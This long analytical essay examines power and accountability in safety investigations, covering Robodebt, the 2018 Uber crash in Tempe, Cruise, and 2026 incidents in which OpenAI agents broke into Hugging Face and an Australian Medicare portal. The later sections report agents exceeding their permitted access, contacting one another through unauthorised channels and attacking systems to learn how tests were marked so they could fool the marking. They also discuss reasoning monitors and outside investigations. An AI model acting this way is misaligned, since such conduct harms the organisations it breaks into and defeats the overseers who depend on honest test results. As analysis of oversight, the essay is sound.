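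A more basic objection is that the weights describe a distribution but don't show who caused it. Ann may have a high weight because she knows the manager, because a minister ordered the agency to protect people with steady jobs, or because the agency checks files in alphabetical order. It makes little sense to call Ann powerful except in the first case. The weights for Robodebt would also be the same whether Morrison drove the scheme or his officials misled him. A very low weight for people with irregular work is still a good reason for an investigator to find out who chose the rule, but the answer has to come from the emails, drafts and testimony.

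In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri (2020) had proposed the more practical approach of asking how AI shifts power. She complained that her field works mostly on giving decision-makers accurate information and does very little for the people the data describe, who need ways to investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle a system.

Kalluri's question is easy to apply to Robodebt, without any weights. The scheme shifted work from officials, who previously had to establish a debt, to recipients, who now had to disprove one. An investigator could measure this shift by comparing the time and documents each side needed before and after. A shift of power is not wrong in itself. Matching tax records to catch an employer who underpays staff would also shift power, probably for the better, so Kalluri's question has to come with some view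 about who ought to have power.

Australians still have limited means of contesting automated decisions. In October 2025 the national information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A newer tool for assessing older people's home care often underestimates their needs, and staff are not allowed to correct its results, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the grounds and guarantee a right of review.

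## The Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe and who was held responsible

The Robodebt inquiries concentrated on ministers and senior officials, but when an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, prosecutors charged only the employee behind the wheel. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and homeless. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

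### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds at full braking, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

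| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
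| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely met people doing so and had practised for it with motorised dummies.

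The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator, Vasquez, time to take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, an alarm sounded and the system began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

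The delay was probably not the main fault. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking it was allowed. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed, but the car could no longer avoid Herzberg because the system had not acted in the four seconds before the delay.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed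 perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found that a standard model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and had both systems working together.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave the recording task to the driver, who used a tablet. This let Uber run more test cars, but nobody sat beside the driver anymore. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

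Uber could have checked on its lone operators through the driver-facing camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In under a year, the recordings they did watch, usually after someone had reported a problem, showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the garage that warned drivers about their phones. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

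Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager. This made the same person responsible for getting the cars on the road and for objecting to how they were tested.

Arizona did not require a company testing with a person in the car to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. California required a permit, so a developer who disliked its conditions could test in Arizona instead. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits in California. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor had Uber's testing suspended. The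 state could have stopped the tests earlier, but it had not required companies to provide the information that might have given it a reason to do so.

### One defendant

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and protection against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight.

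Perrow's claim that inquiries stop at operator error only partly fits this case. The board named the operator first, but all six of its recommendations went to organisations: Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of state vehicle administrators. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, accused Uber of complacency too, for deciding that it didn't need a second person because the tests were going well.

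Visual Expert, a site that analyses accidents, objects that the board's conclusion contradicts its own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise automation. A predictable failure can still be a cause, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But the board could have used the same evidence to call Uber's reliance on one unsupervised person the probable cause and Vasquez's distraction a contributing factor. The board says it does not assign blame, but its ranking of causes matters outside the board. Newsday (2023) reported that the board had found Vasquez's inattention to be the main cause.

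The board's treatment of Herzberg is also open to question. It noted that she had taken methamphetamine and that crossing there broke Arizona law. But the central reservation she crossed from had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the two no-crossing signs on that side faced the road. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs that people on the reservation could see. The board's statement of cause includes Herzberg's decision to cross but leaves out the path-like bricks.

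Prosecutors had by then ruled out charges against Uber. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it passed the case to Yavapai County. The Yavapai prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in March 2019, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She also doubted that the video of the collision was accurate and advised having an expert determine what the driver should have seen. As Uber was no longer a suspect, she sent the case back to Maricopa County, so the office that had stepped aside because of its ties to Uber decided whether to charge Uber's employee.

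Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) complained that her employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road had not been held responsible. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

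Longreads (2022) says a magazine feature on the case shows how powerful interests influenced what happened to Vasquez. The evidence for this is incomplete. Polk may have had sound legal reasons for not charging Uber, since it can be hard to prove a crime against a company when no single manager made all the relevant decisions. She also decided eight months before the board published its findings about Uber. But because she did not explain her decision, nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered the disabled brakes or the missing second operator.

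### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. That person takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, which preserves the reputation of the system and its makers. Her main examples were the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected.

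Vasquez had more control than this description suggests. She could have braked or steered at any time, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked back up about one second before it. Records from the streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

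According to Newsday, her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. If so, her employer's software had distracted her. But she had told investigators she was using the tablet, and its data showed she was not. The camera could not show what she was looking at. On any of these accounts she was not watching the road, and the prosecutor said that watching it was her "one job".

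Vasquez's job was to watch an automated system, which people do badly. Research cited by the NTSB shows that they notice failures less often when failures are rare, so each improvement in Uber's software would have made her task harder. The scope of her power, in Dahl's terms, was limited to one car for one shift, and she had no say over the disabled emergency braking, the one-second delay or the lack of a second operator.

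Vasquez would probably have prevented the crash if she had been paying attention, but Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented it too, and a colleague beside her might well have told her to put the phone away. The criminal case dealt only with her inattention. In that sense she was a moral crumple zone, even though she was at fault. The board's investigation did not treat her that way, because it explained her distraction partly by Uber's decisions and published its findings about them.

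Tempe is a weak test of Elish's idea because most legal systems would hold a driver in Vasquez's position at least partly responsible. A better test would be a crash in which the operator was watching the road and still reacted too late. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car fails. That question would be central to such a case, but Vasquez had more than an instant to respond.

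### Cruise and what regulators heard

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had no operator on board to blame, and the dispute soon turned to what Cruise had told the authorities.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In January 2024, a law firm with no statutory powers, hired by Cruise, reported that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm also reported that a poor internet connection had interrupted some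 of the showings. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, then admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Both Boeing and Cruise thus faced criminal charges over what they told a regulator, not over how their machines injured or killed people. Uber could hardly have committed that offence before the Tempe crash, because Arizona had not required it to report anything. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. A duty to report gives a regulator information and makes it easier to hold the company responsible if the information is false.

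### What a statutory investigator can do

The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash depended first on data. Federal law allows the board to subpoena records and inspect wreckage. Uber supplied the sensor data, a playback of the crash and the recordings from inside the car, so investigators did not have to rely on what Uber's staff or Vasquez remembered. It is impossible to know how much Uber would have handed over to a body that could not compel it. Separate records in Volvo's equipment confirmed the car's speed and movements, but investigators could not check how the system classified Herzberg because only Uber's system recorded that.

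The board also published its reasoning and put supporting documents in a public docket, so critics such as Visual Expert can use the board's own analysis to dispute its conclusion. Its investigators did not work for Uber. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department had access as parties to the investigation, but the board still faulted two of the three.

The NTSB could not make anyone act on its findings. Uber had already restored the second operator and hired safety managers by the time the report came out in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, but Arizona had not changed its rules. The NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in time but was free to reject them.

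NHTSA has enforcement powers that the NTSB lacks, and both agencies have since investigated Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 the NTSB began investigating Waymo cars that had passed school buses in Austin, Texas. That month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison may be fair, but Waymo supplied both the data and the model, and only someone with a legal right to see both could check it properly.

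## The 2026 security incidents at AI companies and who investigated them

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using software tools. The break-in happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability, after agents that were supposed to work separately contacted one another and reached the internet. There was no equivalent of the NTSB to send investigators, and OpenAI investigated itself. It also decided which outsiders could look at the evidence, how long they had and which questions they could pursue.

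### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. According to the technical report, OpenAI staff came across parts of the problem three times before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of internet access that should not have been possible. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the same service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

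The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July apparently did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy, though someone may also have decided it was not worth passing on. OpenAI says its technical report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it has left the question of who told whom to an internal review.

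The two documents also differ in how much they concede. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary written for a wider audience, says they "should have". The summary also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident, but it omits the clearest example, the advice of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the technical report but was harsher, saying the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

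It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight when judging the response in June. Security staff at a large company see many alarms that come to nothing, and those on call did not know what would happen in July. It is harder to make that allowance for 5 July, because responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and the tests were running again two days later.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alarms, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is what Thiokol's engineers needed on the night before the Challenger launch. It also lets fairly junior staff interrupt expensive work. How well the rules work will depend largely on how the company treats the first of them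 to halt an important run over a false alarm.

OpenAI already had software that monitors the reasoning agents write down as they work, but had not applied it to these tests. In the summary, OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may be true, but it is difficult to assess because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight from this incident and no outsider has checked the claim. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

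Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It made this public a day later.

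That was quick, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done if it had been free to stay silent, because Hugging Face had already published and its records of the attack contained the name of an OpenAI server. Those records also provide a partial check on OpenAI's account, much as Volvo's equipment did at Tempe. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, almost a month before OpenAI did.

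### Six days on the premises

The outside investigation came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published one joint report, though some coverage suggests there were two. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

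OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, at the end of July. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards of May and the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI was investigating itself.

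Bachrach and Baratz had to look for agenda power in unspoken rules and unvoiced grievances, but at OpenAI it was written into the terms of the investigation. The terms excluded the questions that an accident investigator would normally ask an organisation, such as why the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI may have had a practical reason to exclude them, because three people could hardly have answered them in two days, though OpenAI had also set that time limit.

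The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data and rely partly on OpenAI's description of it. They also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

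The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to another of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered most of the remaining agents in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They didn't catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using this model was roughly like asking a suspect's colleague to summarise the evidence, but it was probably the only way to get through so much material in six days.

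OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators revised the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

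The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they were conscious that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The concern could have this effect without any threat from OpenAI. METR depends on good relations with the companies whose models it studies, and it also sincerely wants them to keep sharing information, so caution served both its interests and its principles. A trainee surgeon who needs a reference is in a similar position, though few trainees disclose this publicly.

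The investigators had some power too, because OpenAI presumably needed them to produce a report that people would believe. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

OpenAI calls the work of METR's investigators an independent investigation. They were not on the company's payroll and reached their own conclusions, but unlike the NTSB at Tempe, they had no power to compel evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that in serious cases outsiders should lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data. At OpenAI, its investigators could not run the main model or look into how it was trained.

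OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". An expert in that role works for the client company, which normally decides whether anyone else sees the results.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood, but they did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Both accounts therefore cover the same days in July, but only OpenAI's covers the weeks before and after.

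OpenAI and METR agree on most of what happened during the attack on Hugging Face, but differ most clearly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up answers. METR found that the agents could already produce answers, and that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marking system. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attack, based on METR's account, as an elaborate cover-up.

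The accounts differ partly in emphasis, because OpenAI also describes agents worrying about how their work would be marked. In METR's classification of 100 agents, the main motive was an interest in the marking for about 60 and a search for solutions or other agents' work for about 30. An AI model did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. The emphasis still matters, because an organised effort to deceive the examiner sounds more alarming than looking up answers, which is a familiar nuisance in AI testing.

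OpenAI's technical report also attributes the incident to an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible test questions, persistent models and agents that led one another astray. The investigators could not test this description because the wider pattern was outside their scope. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. METR had by then counted 44 cases, across several developers, of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. The Hugging Face attack may well have been exceptional in scale, but agents evidently exceeded their permitted limits more often than OpenAI's description suggests.

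Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. The instructions matter for judging responsibility because they are the part of the test that people at OpenAI wrote or chose. METR describes them only in outline, but says they made clear that agents should solve each problem in one specified way.

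### The Medicare portal

The second case is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim had not noticed the intrusion. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

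OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and Centrelink, at 2:42 in the morning on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

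Staff at Services Australia found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness it described. OpenAI had waited 29 days to tell the government, which then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The email's wording and destination may have contributed to the government's delay. It said that an OpenAI model had got in, but it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where outsiders routinely report weaknesses in government websites.

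Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This does not show that Altman knew about the intrusion. If he knew, he could easily have told Marles but did not. If he did not know, OpenAI had the same problem as NASA in getting bad news to its leaders.

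A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but that he now thought it better to give people partial information early.

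His explanation is plausible, since first accounts of an intrusion are often wrong. But Services Australia did not need a full account to start repairing the portal, and the delay let OpenAI decide when it could start. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, but his answer also means that for almost three months the Australian government depended entirely on a foreign company to learn that someone had broken into its website.

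The hearing produced new facts, including the figure of more than 100 organisations and confirmation that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. But the committee had to take Kwon's word for them. Anthropic, a competitor whose agents had also broken into other organisations' websites, told the hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites, and the committee had to take its word for that too.

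The Australian government was not very open either. It ordered a rapid review and on 10 November published the 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted, but not the findings behind them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the prime minister's department ran the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia. Services Australia therefore helped to write the official account even though its own handling of the email was in question. Much of what the public knows about delays inside the government comes from documents released on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the intrusion before ministers were ready.

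The police did not investigate, and HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had received no formal report of a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

The public had even less information about Google's case. The company confirmed that an incident had occurred during a test in May only after a press report in September. If some incidents become known only when a journalist asks, outsiders cannot reliably count them or compare companies' records. Late publicity does not prove concealment, because a company can inform the people affected privately.

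### The case for voluntary disclosure

AI companies have reasonable arguments for handling these matters themselves, including speed and expertise. METR's investigators were at OpenAI eight days after the company admitted its involvement, and they published within seven weeks of the attack, while the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. As for expertise, OpenAI told the Australians that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could do this, and none could have done it in August without the company's help.

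A third argument is security, since a detailed account of how agents got into a system can help criminals do the same. It makes sense to repair the weakness before publishing the account. OpenAI reported the flaws it found to the software's maker and worked with the maker to check the repairs before publishing. Companies may also be more candid if candour does not lead to punishment, as managers in the Norwegian oil industry argued about their regulator. METR's footnote shows that outside researchers share this concern.

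Security is a strong reason not to publish immediately, but a weak reason to keep an investigator from seeing everything in confidence. It also doesn't account for all of OpenAI's redactions, many of which METR attributes to intellectual property. Investigators can use a company's expertise without putting the company in charge. Under the NTSB's party system, a manufacturer's engineers contribute to the investigation, but the manufacturer doesn't choose the questions. As for speed, OpenAI moved quickly once Hugging Face had published, but slowly when only OpenAI knew.

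OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Who would gain power from the remedies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could learn about problems much earlier than investigators who arrive after an attack. An outsider who heard about the message board in late May might well have asked more questions about it. But a company can decline to renew its invitation to evaluators whose questions it dislikes. Boeing's authorised representatives, by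 contrast, held delegated legal authority but worked for the company they were checking. Evaluators would be in a stronger position with a fixed term and the right to publish without the company's approval.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for each to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. It would mainly strengthen company directors by giving them a formal way to learn about incidents, which would be useful given how little OpenAI's leaders apparently knew on 5 July. It gives no power to outsiders who think a company has broken its promises.

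Illinois has made audits a legal requirement, which lets the state hold companies to them in a way that an accord cannot. An auditor's power under any such law depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the audit covers particular incidents or only the company's written policies. For example, an auditor who had read only OpenAI's procedures in June would not have learned about the advice of 27 June.

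Two US inquiries are better placed to uncover decisions of that kind. In September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the commission was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the same month. The commission can legally demand documents, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. The House committee's work on the 737 MAX showed how much investigators can learn from internal emails. But the commission's job is to enforce the law and a senator also has political aims, so neither is likely to put lessons for safety first.

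Australia's plans would give more power to government. The government intends to introduce a law in 2027 that would create a regulator able to evaluate AI models independently and impose significant penalties. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that companies would have to report incidents, although the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which partly answers the worry about candour.

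A disclosure deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened OpenAI's 29 days of silence. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when the company had not yet looked, and it could even reward companies for not looking. The review also recommended considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems, which would give companies a reason to look but would also give their lawyers a reason to be careful about what staff write down.

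Whistleblower protection would give power to employees, who are often the first to know about a problem. There is no evidence that OpenAI silenced the team that noticed the agents in May, or that anyone on it wanted to go outside the company. Anyone who did would have needed protection from dismissal and somewhere to take the information. A regulator with the right to inspect would be more useful to them than a public inbox. Protection would not have helped with the decision of 27 June if the on-call staff honestly thought the test could safely continue.

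AI company employees can also act together, as they did in the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a joint letter is less risky than complaining alone, and does not require anyone to reveal confidential documents. A letter cannot compel a company to act, and its influence depends on how many people sign and how hard they would be to replace.

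## Should power be a central variable in safety analysis?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not need to stop, although the agents in the test were using an internal service as a message board. A safety researcher could explain that advice by what the staff did not know, what they had come to see as normal, or who had the authority to halt an expensive test. Researchers who want power to be central to safety analysis think their field too readily attributes failures to missing information or a poor safety culture. Their opponents think that power is too vague a concept to explain much, or that engineers already have a better way to describe authority.

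### What talk of safety culture leaves out

Antonsen's 2009 criticism mainly concerned research on safety culture. According to Dekker and Nyce, he argued that researchers who ignore power maintain an unrealistically harmonious picture of organisations. This picture makes improving people's attitudes seem the obvious remedy for a low survey score, even where managers and workers want different things. Antonsen and Almklov later drew attention to what happens when groups with different expertise, language and methods have to work together on a poorly defined safety problem.

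Silbey is more concerned with who ends up responsible. One of her examples is an accident at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged safety largely by how often individual workers got hurt, a rate that had been improving. An independent panel said this rate reflected slips and falls, not how safely BP designed, ran and maintained its plants. BP also named worker fatigue as one of the root causes and treated it as a fact about its workers, but the panel found that they were tired because management chose to rely on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

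The case does not entirely support Silbey, though. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, and still held the corporate board responsible. Silbey accepts that talk of culture need not focus on low-level workers, but her example shows that a company can use it to shift attention to them, and companies often have a reason to do so.

Silbey also offers a historical explanation for the popularity of the term "safety culture". From the nineteenth century, regulators, insurers, unions and courts spread the cost of accidents and gave firms financial reasons to prevent them. This system weakened from the 1980s, as the term spread. Silbey found no references to it before 1980, 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 from 2000 to 2007. She claims only that the two trends went together. However, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 also helped to spread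 the term, and Norway told its oil companies to promote a sound safety culture while its unions and regulator were still strong.

Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, draw on Foucault to argue that researchers and institutions produced safety culture by writing about it, rather than discovering something that already existed. Researchers build questionnaires on the assumptions that safety is an organisation's core value and that managers and workers must both commit to it. Regulators put the same assumptions into their guides, and companies change their practices to match. Researchers who then study those companies are likely to find what they assumed.

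Henriqson and colleagues think this affects how people behave. Workers who know that supervisors or recorders may be observing them start to watch themselves. Consultants rank organisations on scales such as one from "pathological" to "generative". Treating safety as a shared value also hides its conflicts with production. In one study they cite, managers stressed machine time and waste in some settings and safety in others, and the researchers found three distinct cultures in the same organisation.

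The most useful evidence they mention is Collinson's 1999 research on North Sea oil installations. When the company tied safety to performance assessments, supervisors often blamed and penalised individuals, despite an official policy of open communication, and the incentives discouraged reporting. This is an example of power working through routine, as Foucault described it. Researchers can test this, because reports should become more frequent if the company stops linking safety to assessments.

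### Safety in power, power in safety

The title of Dekker and Nyce's article refers to two ways of thinking about power. "Safety in power" means that having power protects people. A nurse is safer if she can challenge a surgeon, and a manufacturer is safer if it can say what caused a crash. On this view, power is a possession, and the usual remedy is to give more of it to people lower down, as crew training tries to do. "Power in safety" means that power is involved as soon as anyone takes up safety as a topic, because somebody has to decide what counts as a hazard, an error or good evidence.

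Dekker and Nyce give examples of how researchers overlook these decisions. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study high reliability organisations, wrote in 2007 that failure means a lapse in detection. Dekker and Nyce object that "lapse" is a judgement someone made afterwards, and that stating it as a fact hides who made it. They also argue that advice to share concern about hazards or adopt flexible rules seldom mentions who sets the priorities.

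Dekker has tried to study power in safety in obstetrics, though the subject may sound too abstract for research. He used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell danger from normal variation from the amount of evidence the person needs before acting. Clinicians of different ranks influenced both this ability and this threshold in one another to bring about the treatment they thought right. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same case in different words, or from colleagues of different ranks, and measuring how much evidence they need before acting.

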